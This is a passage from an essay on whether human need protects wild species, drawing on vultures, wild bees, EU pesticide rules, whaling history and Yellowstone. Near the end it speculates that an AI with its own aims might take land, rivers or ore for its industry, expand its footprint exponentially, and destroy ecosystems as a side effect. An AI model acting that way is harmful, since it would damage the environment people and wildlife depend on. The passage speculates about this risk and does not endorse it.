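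In China, recognizing the need for the birds was enough because one man could end the campaign, and rice and wheat harvests gradually recovered. India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, but millions of farmers there decide for themselves which drug to use. The main safer drug costs about the same but takes about four hours to work on a cow instead of fifteen minutes. A farmer who uses diclofenac gets a healthy cow sooner, while everyone nearby shares the loss of the vultures. Undercover checks still find the banned drugs widely on sale, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024), though conservation groups have had some success with "vulture safe" zones, especially in Nepal. Even if every farmer stopped using the drugs tomorrow, India's vultures would recover slowly because they do not breed until they are five and lay only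 one or two eggs a year.

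## Wild bees and crop pollination

Almost everyone has heard that bees pollinate crops, whereas few people in India knew how much vultures did for them until the vultures were gone. Farming worldwide also came to depend steadily more on pollinators between 1961 and 2016, according to *Global agricultural productivity is threatened by increasing pollinator dependence*. If a real and familiar need is enough to protect a large share of wild species, it should have protected most wild bees.

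### What pollination is worth

A plant forms seeds, and usually a fruit around them, after pollen reaches the female part of its flower. Wheat and rice use wind or their own pollen, so people would still have bread without bees. Most apple trees need pollen from another variety, which bees carry from tree to tree as they feed. Tomato flowers can use their own pollen, but something has to shake it loose, and bumblebees do this by gripping the flower and buzzing.

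*An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides* lists 87 major food crops that depend on animal pollination and account for 35 percent of the volume of crops grown. Most of these crops would still produce something without bees, so the figure does not mean, as people often assume, that a third of all food would disappear. In 2016 IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that 5 to 8 percent of world crop production, with a market value of $235 billion to $577 billion a year, is directly due to animal pollinators. This is still the most widely cited estimate.

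Like Costanza's total for the whole biosphere, the estimate values a complete loss, which is not a choice anyone faces. It leaves out wild plants and doesn't allow for farmers switching to other crops. *Spatial and Temporal Trends of Global Pollination Benefit* points out that such values measure the benefit people receive, not the condition of the insects that supply it. If a country plants more almonds, the value of its pollination can rise while its wild bees die out.

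### The bees on the crops

*Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation* (Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues, 2015) combined 90 studies of 1,394 fields on five continents to find out which bees farmers rely on. Between them, the fields grew 20 crops that need bees for a full harvest. Observers had caught 73,649 wild bees on the flowers and identified their species.

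Kleijn and colleagues could estimate the bees' value per hectare for 53 of the studies. They multiplied together the crop's price, its yield, the fraction of the yield that would be lost without pollination, and the fraction of flower visits made by the bees. Suppose an orchard produces 20 tonnes of apples per hectare at $500 a tonne, would lose 65 percent of them without pollination, and gets half its flower visits from wild bees. The wild bees are then worth 20 × 500 × 0.65 × 0.5, or $3,250 per hectare.

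Wild bees contributed an average of $3,251 a hectare to crop production, slightly more than the $2,913 from managed honeybees. The figure for wild bees ranged from $7 to $14,252. The method may overstate what a farmer would lose without wild bees, since honeybees might make some of the missing visits to flowers. But wild bees' pollination is clearly valuable, and the remaining question is how many species provide it.

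| Wild bees | Share of known species in the regions studied | Share of wild bees on the crops |
|---|---|---|
| All species found on crops | 12.6% | 100% |
| Species making at least 5% of visits in some study | 2.0% | Almost 80% |
| Threatened species, in the four countries with official lists | 44% on average | 0.3% |

Nearly half of all bee species in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom are threatened, yet observers found only 12 threatened species in 19 studies. This is partly a matter of definition, because a species that has become rare is seldom found anywhere. Kleijn and colleagues acknowledge that many of these bees pollinated crops when farming was less intensive.

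The most useful bees also survive well on farmland. Where almost no meadow, heath or woodland remained, they made up about 92 percent of the bees on farmland, compared with 40 percent where such habitats covered half the land. Their numbers were about the same in both places, but the other species had declined where little habitat remained. Measures such as planting wildflowers roughly tripled the number of useful bees on average. A farmer who cares only about pollination can therefore sow a strip of flowers beside the field and has no reason to protect a distant heath where the rare bees live.

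Kleijn and colleagues conclude that the value of crop pollination cannot justify protecting most bee species, and that moral arguments remain essential. Their evidence is stronger than Ridder's general point that many services need only a few suitable species, because they counted the bee species in hundreds of fields.

### More farms, more species

Three years later, a team that included four of the same scientists reached a rather different conclusion in *Species turnover promotes the importance of bee diversity for crop pollination at regional scales*. Winfree, Reilly and colleagues studied 48 watermelon, blueberry and cranberry fields in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They counted the pollen grains that different bees left on flowers, then looked for the smallest set of species that could give every field at least half the average amount of pollination.

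One field needed 5.5 bee species on average, but all 48 fields together needed 55. Raising the required pollination to three quarters of the average increased the total to 79, most of the species found. Different bees lived at different farms, so each additional farm tended to add species to the total.

The two studies reach different conclusions largely because they measure different things. Imagine ten farms of equal size, nine pollinated by a common bumblebee and the tenth by a rare mining bee. Kleijn's method adds up the visits across all the farms, so the bumblebee accounts for 90 percent of them and the mining bee looks unimportant. Winfree's method requires enough pollination at every farm, so it counts both species, because the tenth farm depends on the mining bee.

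Winfree's requirement is strict, though. A field with few bees may need all its species to reach half the regional average, whether or not the crop needs that much pollen. Its owner could also rent honeybees instead. Even 79 species are a minority of the bees in the region, since New Jersey alone has more than 300. *The value of pollinator species diversity* (Kremen 2018), a commentary on the study, cites an estimate that 12 percent of the world's 20,000 bee species help pollinate crops. That is about 2,400 species, far more than the few that dominate any one field, but it leaves out the other 88 percent.

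Pollination also requires more bee species over longer periods. Ecologists found that American watermelon and blueberry farms needed about two to three times as many species to maintain pollination for a whole season as for a single day. Different bees are active in different weeks, and a species that is common one summer may be scarce the next, so a farm may need even its rare bees in poor years.

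### Spare species as insurance

If a farm depends on one bee species whose numbers typically vary by 40 percent from year to year, its pollination will vary by about as much. With four equally useful species that vary independently, the total varies by only 20 percent, and with sixteen by 10 percent, because the variation is divided by the square root of the number of species. The first few extra species therefore add the most stability.

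This calculation fails when a drought or an insecticide harms many species at once. It then helps to have bees that react differently. Bumblebees, for example, will fly in cold weather that keeps honeybees in the hive. *Bee Species Diversity Enhances Productivity and Stability in a Perennial Crop*, a study of blueberries, describes diverse wild bees as a hedge against losses of managed ones. Because nobody can be sure which species will cope with the next shock, people have a material reason to keep some that seem unnecessary now.

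Some evidence from working farms supports this effect. *Wild insect diversity increases inter-annual stability in global crop pollinator communities* combined 43 studies of 21 crops and found that pollinator numbers were steadier from year to year where there were more species. But the three most common species caused most of the variation, so a farmer might still find it worthwhile to look after those three.

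Kleijn and colleagues had anticipated the insurance argument and replied that it applies only to bees that can use crops. Many bees collect pollen from particular families of wild plants and may be unable to raise young on anything else, so those that ignore apple blossom will probably not start visiting it in bad years.

### How many species do all the services need?

In an online discussion, people interested in conservation estimated that all known ecosystem services together depend on perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the world's species. They started by guessing how many species each service requires in one region, such as about 15 for flood control and 20 for water supply, and assumed that honeybees could replace wild bees. This gave roughly 90 to 160 species per region. Multiplying by 85 to 500 types of ecosystem gave between 7,500 and 81,500 species, which is less than 1 percent of the 8.7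 million that may exist. The 1 to 10 percent range therefore already includes an allowance for what the calculation missed.

The estimate is very rough. Some of the numbers for individual services had no data behind them, and the list left out services such as soil formation that support the others. The estimate also relies on the assumption that people know exactly which species they need. A precise percentage would mean little, because the total number of species is itself uncertain by a factor of several.

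A critic replied that species that seem unnecessary are insurance, because one kind of tree may survive a drought that kills another. The person who made the estimate agreed that it had left out long-term resilience, but doubted that including it would bring the total to even half of all species. The bee studies support that doubt, since the number of useful species rises with area and time but still falls well short of all bee species. Neither the bee studies nor the online estimate counts the possible value of species as a store of genetic information.

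### The popularity of honeybees

Public concern about bees has often centered on the honeybee, which is a farm animal in most of the world. Beekeepers breed honeybees, house them, treat their diseases and replace lost colonies. *Towards pollinator stewardship in all policies* (Zhang, 2026), a white paper from eight European research projects, classes managed honeybees as livestock and says they are not in decline, though colonies in many countries have health problems. Many wild pollinators, however, are declining. *Bayer criticizes “wrong” EU neonicotinoid ban, while bee campaigners hail victory* (Food Ingredients First, 2018) described both groups as declining, calling "dwindling populations of wild and honeybees" crucial to crops.

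Somebody who wants to save bees may buy a honeybee hive, which does nothing for most wild species. Large numbers of honeybees can harm wild bees by competing with them for pollen and nectar. But concern for honeybees can help wild bees if it persuades a government to restrict something that harms both.

### Europe's insecticide ban

This seems to have happened with neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through a plant's tissues and attack insects' nerves. They reach the pollen and nectar, so they can poison bees that the farmer never meant to kill. The European Union restricted three of them in 2013: imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam. In 2018 it banned their use outside permanent greenhouses.

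When national governments backed the ban, the European Commission (2018) said that protecting bees "concerns biodiversity, food production and the environment". The legal text on clothianidin, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/784* (2018), gives less weight to food and never mentions a loss of harvests. It cites the EU's high standard of protection for animal health and the manufacturers' failure to supply information needed to rule out further risks to bees. Many of the risks it lists are to honeybee colonies, but it also covers bumblebees and solitary bees.

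On the first test, the need for pollination probably made the ban easier to pass, but there is no clear sign that it was the deciding factor. American farmers also need bees, and the United States has not adopted a similar ban. Five neonicotinoids remain in use there on many crops, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Comment on Draft Settlement Agreement Resolving Unreasonable Delay Claim* (2026). A proposed settlement would require the EPA to decide by April 30, 2027 whether to stop allowing their residues in food.

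The EU has gone further since 2018 and now bans four neonicotinoids. Since March 7, 2026, it has also applied a zero limit to residues of clothianidin and thiamethoxam in imported food (Bergoënd, 2026, *Les aliments importés soumis à de nouvelles restrictions concernant les pesticides nocifs*). Such limits normally protect consumers, but this one is meant to protect pollinators abroad. It also helps European farmers, who no longer have to compete with foreign growers using chemicals banned in the EU.

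On September 30, 2026, the member states agreed on a position that would allow similar limits for other unapproved pesticides that endanger bees or groundwater, according to Világgazdaság's *Kiskaput zárna be az unió* (2026). The United States, Brazil, Japan and India have asked the EU to change the plan. The dispute also covers acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid that the EU allows but France bans. On December 1, a European Parliament committee voted to block higher limits for its residues in foods including honey and plums, according to *Acetamiprid in food* (2026) by the campaign group PAN Europe.

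Europe has been less willing to reduce overall pesticide use. DW's *The EU is Failing to Cut Pesticide Use* (2026) reports that the EU has abandoned a proposed law to halve pesticide use by 2030. A former EU commissioner had defended the proposal by warning that losing pollinators would threaten food supplies. Pesticide sales in 2024 were 8 percent higher than in 2023 but 14 percent lower than in 2015.

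### Targets for wild pollinators

The EU's Nature Restoration Regulation, in force since August 2024, sets a broader goal, requiring countries to improve pollinator diversity and reverse the decline of pollinators by 2030. It covers butterflies, moths and hoverflies as well as bees, including species that no farmer depends on. On the second test, the law protects much more than the crop argument alone could justify.

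Progress so far has mostly been planning. Only seven of the 27 EU countries submitted draft plans by the September 1, 2026 deadline, according to Eunews' *Twenty EU countries do not have a draft of the Nature Restoration* (2026). The European Commission's *EU countries submit draft plans on restoring nature* (2026) says that final plans are due within a year. That would leave a little over two years to meet the pollinator target.

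People also support the target for reasons other than crops. In March 2026, about 100 randomly chosen Europeans aged 18 to 29 finished a nine-month assembly on wild pollinators. The Brussels Times' *EU youth demand urgent action on pollinators as ecosystems face risks* reports that they asked for less pesticide use and for more habitat, both on farms and in cities, where it would do little for Europe's apple harvest.

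### Hives, self-fertile crops and robots

Hired honeybees already substitute for wild bees. Each February, beekeepers truck a large share of America's hives to California's almond orchards. *Valuing Insect Pollination Services to Safeguard Crop Pollination in South Africa* explains that a grower can bring managed bees to the crop, but wild pollinators have to live nearby and need other flowers when the crop is not in bloom. A grower who hires hives can therefore plant more trees on the land that fed the wild bees.

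Hives are an imperfect substitute for wild bees. *Agricultural Policies Exacerbate Honeybee Pollination Service Supply-Demand Mismatches Across Europe* warns that a crash in honeybee numbers could make hives very expensive to hire. In Britain, honeybees could supply 70 percent of the pollination that crops needed in 1984 but only 34 percent in 2007, so wild insects apparently made up the difference.

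Some crops need less insect pollination than their initial fruit set would indicate. The 2025 study *Evidence of widespread pollen limitation in diverse specialty crops on commercial farms* compared flowers that insects could reach with flowers that they could not. In Gala apples, insects raised the share of flowers that set fruit by 48 percentage points. But growers remove many young apples so that the rest grow larger, and after this thinning the difference was only 1.1 points. In blueberries, which were not thinned, the difference was 37.3 points.

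Breeders have also produced self-fertile varieties of some crops, including almonds, that need fewer bees or none. Tomatoes are already self-fertile, and growers can use a chemical growth regulator to make the fruit develop. *Effects of different pollination methods on tomato fruits' quality and metabolism* (2025) reports a trial in which flowers treated this way set fruit as often as those visited by bees, but the tomatoes were about 12 percent lighter than those pollinated by bumblebees.

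Robots now pollinate tomatoes too. Polly, a greenhouse robot entering the market in October 2026, finds open flowers with cameras and loosens their pollen with a puff of air. A product manager quoted in *Are Robots a New Pollination Tool* (Martin, 2026) says it is designed to work alongside bumblebees. China's GEAIR robot, which plant breeders use, brushes pollen onto a tomato flower in under 10 seconds, according to the Global Times' *Smart breeding robot unveils embodied AI version capable of pollination, collecting data*. Scientists first had to alter the plant so the robot could reach the female part of the flower.

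A hectare of apple trees can have a million flowers, which stay open for only a week or two. A robot that took 10 seconds per flower and worked day and night would need almost four months to pollinate them all. Even if only a tenth of them needed pollen, it would take nearly 12 days. Bees are still much cheaper outdoors, although faster machines could change that.

Simpler machines already help one outdoor crop, olives. In Italian trials reported in *Pollen limitation and a phenological climate inversion drive olive yield instability*, mechanically pollinated trees in 2025 still had fruit from 4.4 percent of their flowers after about 100 days, compared with 1.0 percent for trees left to the wind. Mechanical pollination also did better in 2026. However, olives don't need bees, so these trials don't test whether machines can replace bees.

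The third test has only a partial answer so far, because no substitute has ended farmers' need for wild bees. Where growers can rent hives cheaply, crop pollination gives them little reason to keep land for wild bees. Yet after farmers had used managed honeybees for generations, Europe extended legal protection to wild pollinators, including butterflies that pollinate hardly any crops.

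## Whales after the demand for their oil fell

Farmers still need bees, so nobody can be certain how they would treat wild bees if that need ended. People have mostly stopped needing whales, however. They used whale oil in lamps, soap, margarine and machinery, and they now have replacements for all of these uses. While they wanted the oil, they hunted several species almost to extinction, and most of the protection came as demand faded. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the ecosystem services argument.

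### From lamps to margarine

In the early nineteenth century, sperm whale oil gave a bright but expensive light, so it went mostly to lighthouses, city street lamps and wealthy households. The catch of sperm whales had already been falling for about two decades when kerosene lamps spread in the 1860s, because lard oil, plant-based fuels and coal gas had been taking the whalers' customers. Kerosene then took the rest. Messinger and Trembath give this account in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, as a more careful version of the popular story that the drillers who struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859 saved the whales by giving the world kerosene.

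Whaling continued after petroleum reduced the demand for whale oil. Americans kept hunting right whales and bowheads for baleen, the flexible plates in their mouths (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter 1997, *Modern Whaling*). Meanwhile, Norwegians learned to catch rorquals, a group that includes the blue, fin and sei whales. Rorquals had been too fast and strong for men in rowing boats, and they tended to sink when they died. One blue whale towed three boats and a 340-ton steamer for fourteen hours and then escaped. Until the 1860s rorquals survived, much as the !Kung's game did, because hunters could not kill many of them.

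In 1868 the Norwegian Svend Foyn began hunting whales with a cannon that fired an explosive harpoon from the bow of a small steamship. A winch kept the dead whale from sinking, and the work took a dozen men at most. Early in the twentieth century chemists learned to turn liquid whale oil into solid fat for soap and margarine, and by 1929 factories could make good margarine from whale oil alone. During the First World War, whale oil also supplied glycerine for explosives, according to Holt in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*.

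From 1925, factory ships with a ramp at the stern could haul whole whales aboard in the open ocean. Davis and colleagues describe how this freed the whalers from British officials, who had limited licenses and protected calves around the islands where ships used to anchor. The catch soared:

| Hunt | Whales killed |
|---|---|
| All whaling in the nineteenth century | Over 350,000 |
| Northern Norway, 1868–1904 | About 18,000 |
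| Antarctic, 1925 | 10,488 |
| Antarctic, 1930–31 | 40,201 |
| Antarctic, 1931–32 | 9,572 |
| Antarctic, 1937–38 | 46,039 |
| Worldwide, 1900–99 | Nearly 2.9 million |

The last figure comes from Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014), in *Emptying the Oceans*, and is about eight times the nineteenth-century total. About 71 percent of these whales were killed in the Southern Hemisphere. Even sperm whales, which kerosene was supposed to have saved, fared far worse than before. *Emptying the Oceans* reports that whalers killed 761,523 of them in the twentieth century. By the middle of 1962, according to Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*, whalers had killed as many sperm whales that century as in the previous two centuries combined.

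The sociologist Richard York based a 2017 essay, "Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales", on this, as Resilience describes. Messinger and Trembath accept that fossil fuels made industrial whaling possible, but answer that fossil fuels saved the whales a second time by supplying substitutes for the later uses too. Even if that is right, the two rescues were about a hundred years apart, and most of the killing happened between them.

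### Fishermen, quotas and the last blue whale

At least once, people protected whales because they thought they needed them alive. Norwegian herring fishermen noticed that herring and fin whales appeared together, and wrongly concluded that the whales drove the fish toward the shore. They were so angry about whaling that rioters destroyed a whaling station. Conservationists and people who lived near the stinking shore factories joined the fishermen in opposing whaling, and in 1904 Norway prohibited it off its northern coast. As on Tobago, a mistaken belief about an ecosystem service led to protection. The whalers moved to other waters, and within twenty years Norway dropped the ban as part of a campaign to win Antarctic whaling rights from Britain.

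The whaling companies had a sounder reason to keep whales alive, since they needed some to kill the next year. They limited their catches in the early 1930s, but Holt shows that they did so mainly to raise the price of oil after the huge catch of 1930–31 had flooded the market. The companies agreed on quotas that cut production by about a third, but the agreement collapsed after two seasons when Unilever, the largest buyer of whale oil and also a producer, broke with it. Unilever held that market forces would prevent whalers from destroying the stocks.

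In 1946, governments signed a convention that set up the International Whaling Commission, which inherited a yearly Antarctic catch limit of 16,000 "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Three scientists had proposed the limit without knowing how many whales there were. One of them, a Norwegian, admitted that whaling would "soon be a thing of the past" if the number was too high.

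The unit increased the danger to the rarest species. A gunner could fill one unit by chasing one blue whale or two fin whales, which yielded about the same amount of oil. So he had reason to shoot any blue whale he met, however few were left, just as a Piro hunter had reason to shoot the last spider monkey. When blue whales became too scarce to support the fleets, the ships stayed at sea to hunt fin whales, and their gunners could still shoot any blue whales they came across.

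Any member could also exempt itself from a rule by objecting to it. In 1954 the commission voted to stop the killing of blue whales in part of the Antarctic, but a single objection from the Netherlands led to the measure's failure. The Soviet Union lied about how many whales it killed. Rocha and colleagues estimate that it killed 534,204 during the 20th century and failed to report 178,811 of them. It reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere but had killed nearly 18 times as many, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*. Soviet planners set production targets for the fleets, and crews often threw away much of each carcass.

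Most of these failures look like the problem of the commons, in which a whaler who spares a whale may lose it to someone else. But sole ownership might not have saved the whales either, because they breed so slowly. Suppose one company owns 100,000 whales, each worth $10,000 after the cost of catching it, and births exceed natural deaths by 3,000 a year. If the company kills only those 3,000, it earns $30 million a year indefinitely. If it kills all 100,000, sells them at the same price and invests the $1 billion at 5 percent, it earns $50 million a year. A company that cares only about profit will keep the whales only if their population grows at a higher rate than its investments would, or if the last ones cost more to find than they are worth.

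Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, found that rules designed to maximize the early Dutch industry's profit could have saved the bowhead whales it hunted in the eastern Arctic, at least under some assumptions. The whalers' need for whales might therefore have protected the bowheads if someone could have enforced limits on the hunt.

### What ended the slaughter

By the early 1960s the International Whaling Commission could no longer ignore how few whales were left. It gave blue whales complete protection in 1965 and replaced the blue whale unit with separate quotas for each species in the early 1970s. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to suspend all commercial whaling from 1986. Several whaling nations objected, including Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union, although WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) says that every whaling nation agreed.

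Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, conclude that economic forces did more than the moratorium to protect them. The total catch peaked in the early 1960s and had fallen far by the time of the moratorium vote. In their statistical analysis, the most important factors were scarcity, which made each whale more expensive to catch, and rising incomes, which led people to buy fewer whale products. Substitutes and environmental concern also helped, and regulation mostly followed the fall in catches.

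Messinger and Trembath put more weight on substitutes. Vegetable oils had competed with whale oil for decades, and by 1938 American soybeans were helping to drive down its price. Sperm oil was harder to replace in lubricants for engines and gears. At a 1971 lubricant industry meeting, one veteran reported replacements that worked as well and cost about the same, and Messinger and Trembath point out that the main American laws protecting whales came afterward. However, the US government had already listed eight kinds of large whale as endangered in 1970, which led to a ban on importing their products, so the chemists at the meeting were responding to a law as well as to the market. Herschel Smith of the Gulf Oil Corporation had obtained patents covering synthetic versions of sperm oil in 1939.

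Moral concern for whales was also growing. *The Days of Peak Whale* describes a decade of campaigning before the 1982 vote. An album released in 1970 introduced many people to whale song, and activists went to sea in small boats to get between whales and harpoons. By 1982 the commission had 36 member governments, most of which had no whaling industry and gave up nothing by voting for a ban.

Catches probably fell and stayed low for different reasons. Scarcity explains much of the fall, but not why nobody went back to hunting humpbacks once they had recovered. The ban was easy to accept because cheap substitutes meant that few people would miss whale products. But people still had to want the ban, and campaigners mattered more for that than Schneider and Pearce's conclusion suggests.

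The lack of need also became a moral argument against whaling. Holt mentions growing concern that whaling is inhumane and that, because it "no longer satisfies any human need", it should stop. Many people will accept a whale's painful death for food but not for cheaper lipstick. The commission still allows Inuit and other Indigenous hunters to take some whales because they need the meat. On this view, need excuses killing, and campaigners gained ground as whalers lost that excuse, though this could happen only because many people already cared about whales.

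### Whaling in 2026

Norway, Japan and Iceland still hunt whales commercially, but weak demand now limits the catch in all three countries. Norwegians killed 418 minke whales in 2026 out of a quota of 1,641, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026). Japan, which left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, allowed its whalers to kill up to 412 whales across all species in 2026. Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido* reports that they caught 88 minke whales in 2025 out of a quota of 144. According to WAMC, the Japanese ate about 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now eat roughly 5,000.

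Iceland canceled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because they did not look profitable enough, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). The country resumed whaling in June 2026 and had killed 80 fin whales by October. Icelandic authorities have found that a harpooned whale can take up to two hours to die. All Things Nordic's *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (2026) reports that in September the government announced a bill to ban commercial whaling permanently.

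Whales have recovered unevenly. Minke whales have largely recovered, and many humpback populations have grown strongly. The gray whales of the eastern Pacific had fully recovered by the 1990s, but their numbers have dropped sharply since 2016, probably for lack of food. Antarctic blue whales remain at a small fraction of their former number. Only about 30 right whales were left in the eastern North Pacific in 2012, according to NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015). Soviet whalers had killed 762 North Pacific right whales but reported only 11.

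On the first test, material need decided some measures, such as Norway's 1904 law and the quotas of the 1930s, but it does not explain the moratorium, since the countries with the greatest need for whale products opposed it. On the second, the companies needed only enough whales, of any remaining species, to keep their ships busy. On the third, the result is the clearest of any case so far, since protection became much stronger as people found substitutes and has lasted for four decades.

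Economists have since found new uses for living whales. *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales* (Onofri and Nunes, 2015) analyzes both conservation and hunting in terms of the goods and services that whales provide. In 2019 economists at the International Monetary Fund valued an average great whale at more than $2 million, partly because a whale that dies naturally carries carbon equivalent to about 33 tons of carbon dioxide to the seabed. At $50 a ton, that carbon is worth $1,650, so nearly all of the $2 million has to come from other benefits, such as whale-watching and the plankton that grow on whale droppings. Scientists are unsure how much carbon those plankton store. Carbon was not a reason countries voted for the whaling moratorium in 1982.

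### Horseshoe crabs

The horseshoe crab may be going through a similar change now. Americans once ground up millions of the crabs for fertilizer, but had stopped by the 1970s. Drug companies that bleed the crabs for toxin tests had a reason to treat them a little better, because they wanted them alive. The blood sells for $60,000 a gallon, according to The Latecomer, but bleeding still kills up to 150,000 crabs a year.

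Scientists have copied the horseshoe crab's gene for the protein that detects bacterial toxins, and cultured cells can now make that protein. European drug standards have accepted the synthetic test since 2021, and American standards since 2025. As companies switch, they will bleed fewer crabs, but they will also have less reason to care how many there are. Fishermen will still want crabs as bait for eels and whelks. The substitute removes one cause of death, but any further protection depends on people who have no use for the crabs' blood, including birdwatchers, who value the crabs because migrating shorebirds eat their eggs.

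### Needing nature less

Ecomodernists are environmentalists who think technology can separate human welfare from damage to nature. The Breakthrough Institute's *Protecting Nature Because We Want To, Not Because We Have To* uses whales as an example of a general pattern. As people replaced whale oil, firewood and bird droppings with petroleum, coal and factory-made fertilizer, they came to depend less on wild nature and could eventually take less from it. Growing more food on less land and living in dense cities should leave more room for other species.

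Whales fit this account better than timber, the essay's other main example. People have cut more wood in recent years than in 1990, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, although the essay says the world's timber harvest has declined even as the population has grown.

The essay also relies on what ecologists call the environmentalist's paradox. If people depend on ecosystems, damage to ecosystems should make them worse off, yet people have on average become healthier, richer and better educated while most ecosystem services declined. Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues tested four explanations in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox* (2010). They rejected one, that welfare is falling but researchers have measured it badly, because nearly every global indicator they checked was improving, including those for poor and rural countries.

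Researchers found more support for the idea that food matters most. Farmers have produced more food per person, and so far this has outweighed the loss of other services. Technology has also replaced some of what nature did. About 40 percent of the protein people eat depends on nitrogen fertilizer made with fossil fuels. But in one stretch of mangrove, coral reef and seagrass that provided 19 services, people had found technological replacements for only five.

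The remaining explanation from Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues is that damage to nature will harm people later. Canada's cod fishery produced large catches for more than a century, then collapsed in the early 1990s. Almost twenty years after the government closed it, the cod had not come back. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues could not say how long such delays usually last, so they neither confirmed this explanation nor ruled it out. If it is right, people still depend on nature and have yet to feel the effects of the damage.

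Efficiency can also improve while total damage grows. From 1970, the carbon emitted per dollar of world output fell by about 1.3 percent a year, but output grew by about 3.2 percent a year. Emissions therefore still rose by almost 2 percent a year, enough to double in about 37 years.

Some of the apparent improvement comes from moving harm elsewhere. A rich country can keep its own forests and import food grown on land that was deforested abroad. The whales' rescue also moved some harm elsewhere. Messinger and Trembath acknowledge that palm oil, now a key ingredient of margarine, became an environmental problem itself. Growers in Southeast Asia have cleared large areas of rainforest to plant oil palms.

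The Breakthrough Institute concedes that needing less from nature makes it easier to protect, but does not make anyone want to protect it. "We have to choose to care," it writes in its essay. This is the objection that matters most for AI. When whale oil became unnecessary, there were people who cared about whales. The ecomodernist pattern may hold for people largely because they still feel affection and curiosity for things they no longer need.

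### Preserves on 99 percent of the land

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an extreme version of the ecomodernist hope. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and robots do most of the work by 2036. Factories and mines occupy special zones, many people live in giant towers near beaches, and the other 99 percent of the world becomes historic and nature preserves. Much of the robot economy moves into space.

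*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* asks how this would come about. Protected areas cover about 18 percent of the land today, and governments are struggling to reach a target of 30 percent by 2030. The scenario does not explain who would demand more than three times that much, or who would decide which neighborhood becomes a factory. If people drift away to the towers, forests will grow back over empty towns, but nobody will look after the trails at Yosemite or the roofs of Paris. If governments plan the preserves, they will have to persuade people to leave and pay somebody to manage what remains.

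One reader replied that "more AI" could handle the management. That may well solve the labor problem, since the scenario has plenty of robots, but it does not explain who would tell the robots to do the work or why an AI that made its own decisions would agree to it.

In the scenario, output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year. To keep total damage from rising, damage per dollar of output would have to fall by about 41 percent every year, whereas the carbon needed per dollar fell by 1.3 percent a year in the past. Moving industry into space could make up much of the difference, because a mine on the Moon destroys no forest, but somebody would have to choose the Moon over a cheaper site on Earth.

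### What an AI might want instead

People hunted whales for meat and for oil to make soap and margarine. An AI that needed none of these would have no reason to start a whaling industry, and in that respect whales would be safer with it than they were with people in 1930. It would also have no reason to leave some whales alive to hunt the next year. But human demand for whale products caused most of the harm as well as the weak attempts at restraint, so the absence of that demand alone would probably have been good for whales.

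But a wild animal can also die because it is in the way. The North Atlantic right whale is close to extinction even though nobody hunts it anymore. Ships hit the whales and fishing ropes entangle them while the crews are only trying to deliver cargo or catch lobsters in the same water. An AI with no interest in wood could likewise destroy a forest because it wanted the ground for solar panels, the river for cooling or the ore underneath.

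How much of the Earth an AI would want therefore matters more than whether it would want whales. In the discussion of *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, one commenter guesses that even an early superintelligence would need at most 1 percent of the planet's surface, and probably far less, though it might run short of minerals or energy. That would leave room for a lot of wildlife if pollution and heat did not harm the rest. But the guess is about an early stage. If an AI's industry covered 1 percent of the surface and doubled in area every year, it would cover all of it in less than seven years. An AI with no use for nature would stop before then only if it ran out of uses for more land, found it easier to expand elsewhere, or had some other reason to leave the rest alone.

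## Yellowstone and where parks are placed

People have left much land alone because they saw no profitable use for it, and some of the world's most famous parks are on such land. Yellowstone, mostly in the northwest corner of Wyoming, was the first national park in the United States. Its supporters in Congress praised its scenery and promised that the country would lose nothing by preserving it. They hardly mentioned any material need for it.

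### Geysers and toll gates

In 1871 the geologist Ferdinand Hayden led a government expedition of 34 men to the headwaters of the Yellowstone River. He brought the painter Thomas Moran and the photographer William Jackson, whose pictures became some of the best advertisements for a park, according to the Library of Congress (2022). Senators could look at photographs of the geysers while they considered the park bill.

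The bill reached Congress on December 18, 1871, and became law on March 1, 1872. The National Park Service's *Early History of Yellowstone National Park* calls this speed surprising, because most other large land proposals then before Congress failed. But the bill included no funding and covered land the government already owned. The House passed it by 115 votes to 65, largely on party lines.

The *Act Establishing Yellowstone National Park* dedicated the land as a "pleasuring-ground" for the people and ordered officials to preserve its "natural curiosities, or wonders". It named no material purpose, although major rivers rise there and New York would soon protect its own mountain forests largely for their water. Senator Samuel Pomeroy, who managed the bill, mentioned the springs that flow down from the region, but only while explaining that the land was too high to farm.

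The bill's supporters feared that Yellowstone would become another Niagara Falls, where landowners had fenced off the best views and charged people to see them. *The Yellowstone Park*, a report that Hayden drafted and the House Committee on the Public Lands adopted, warned that people were waiting for spring to do the same at Yellowstone and to sell pieces of the hot springs' mineral deposits. Senator Lyman Trumbull, whose son had explored the region in 1870, imagined a man settling across the only path to the geysers and charging every visitor up to five dollars. Two senators also worried about the park's game. The law banned killing it wantonly or for profit, but Pomeroy explained that campers could still hunt for their own food.

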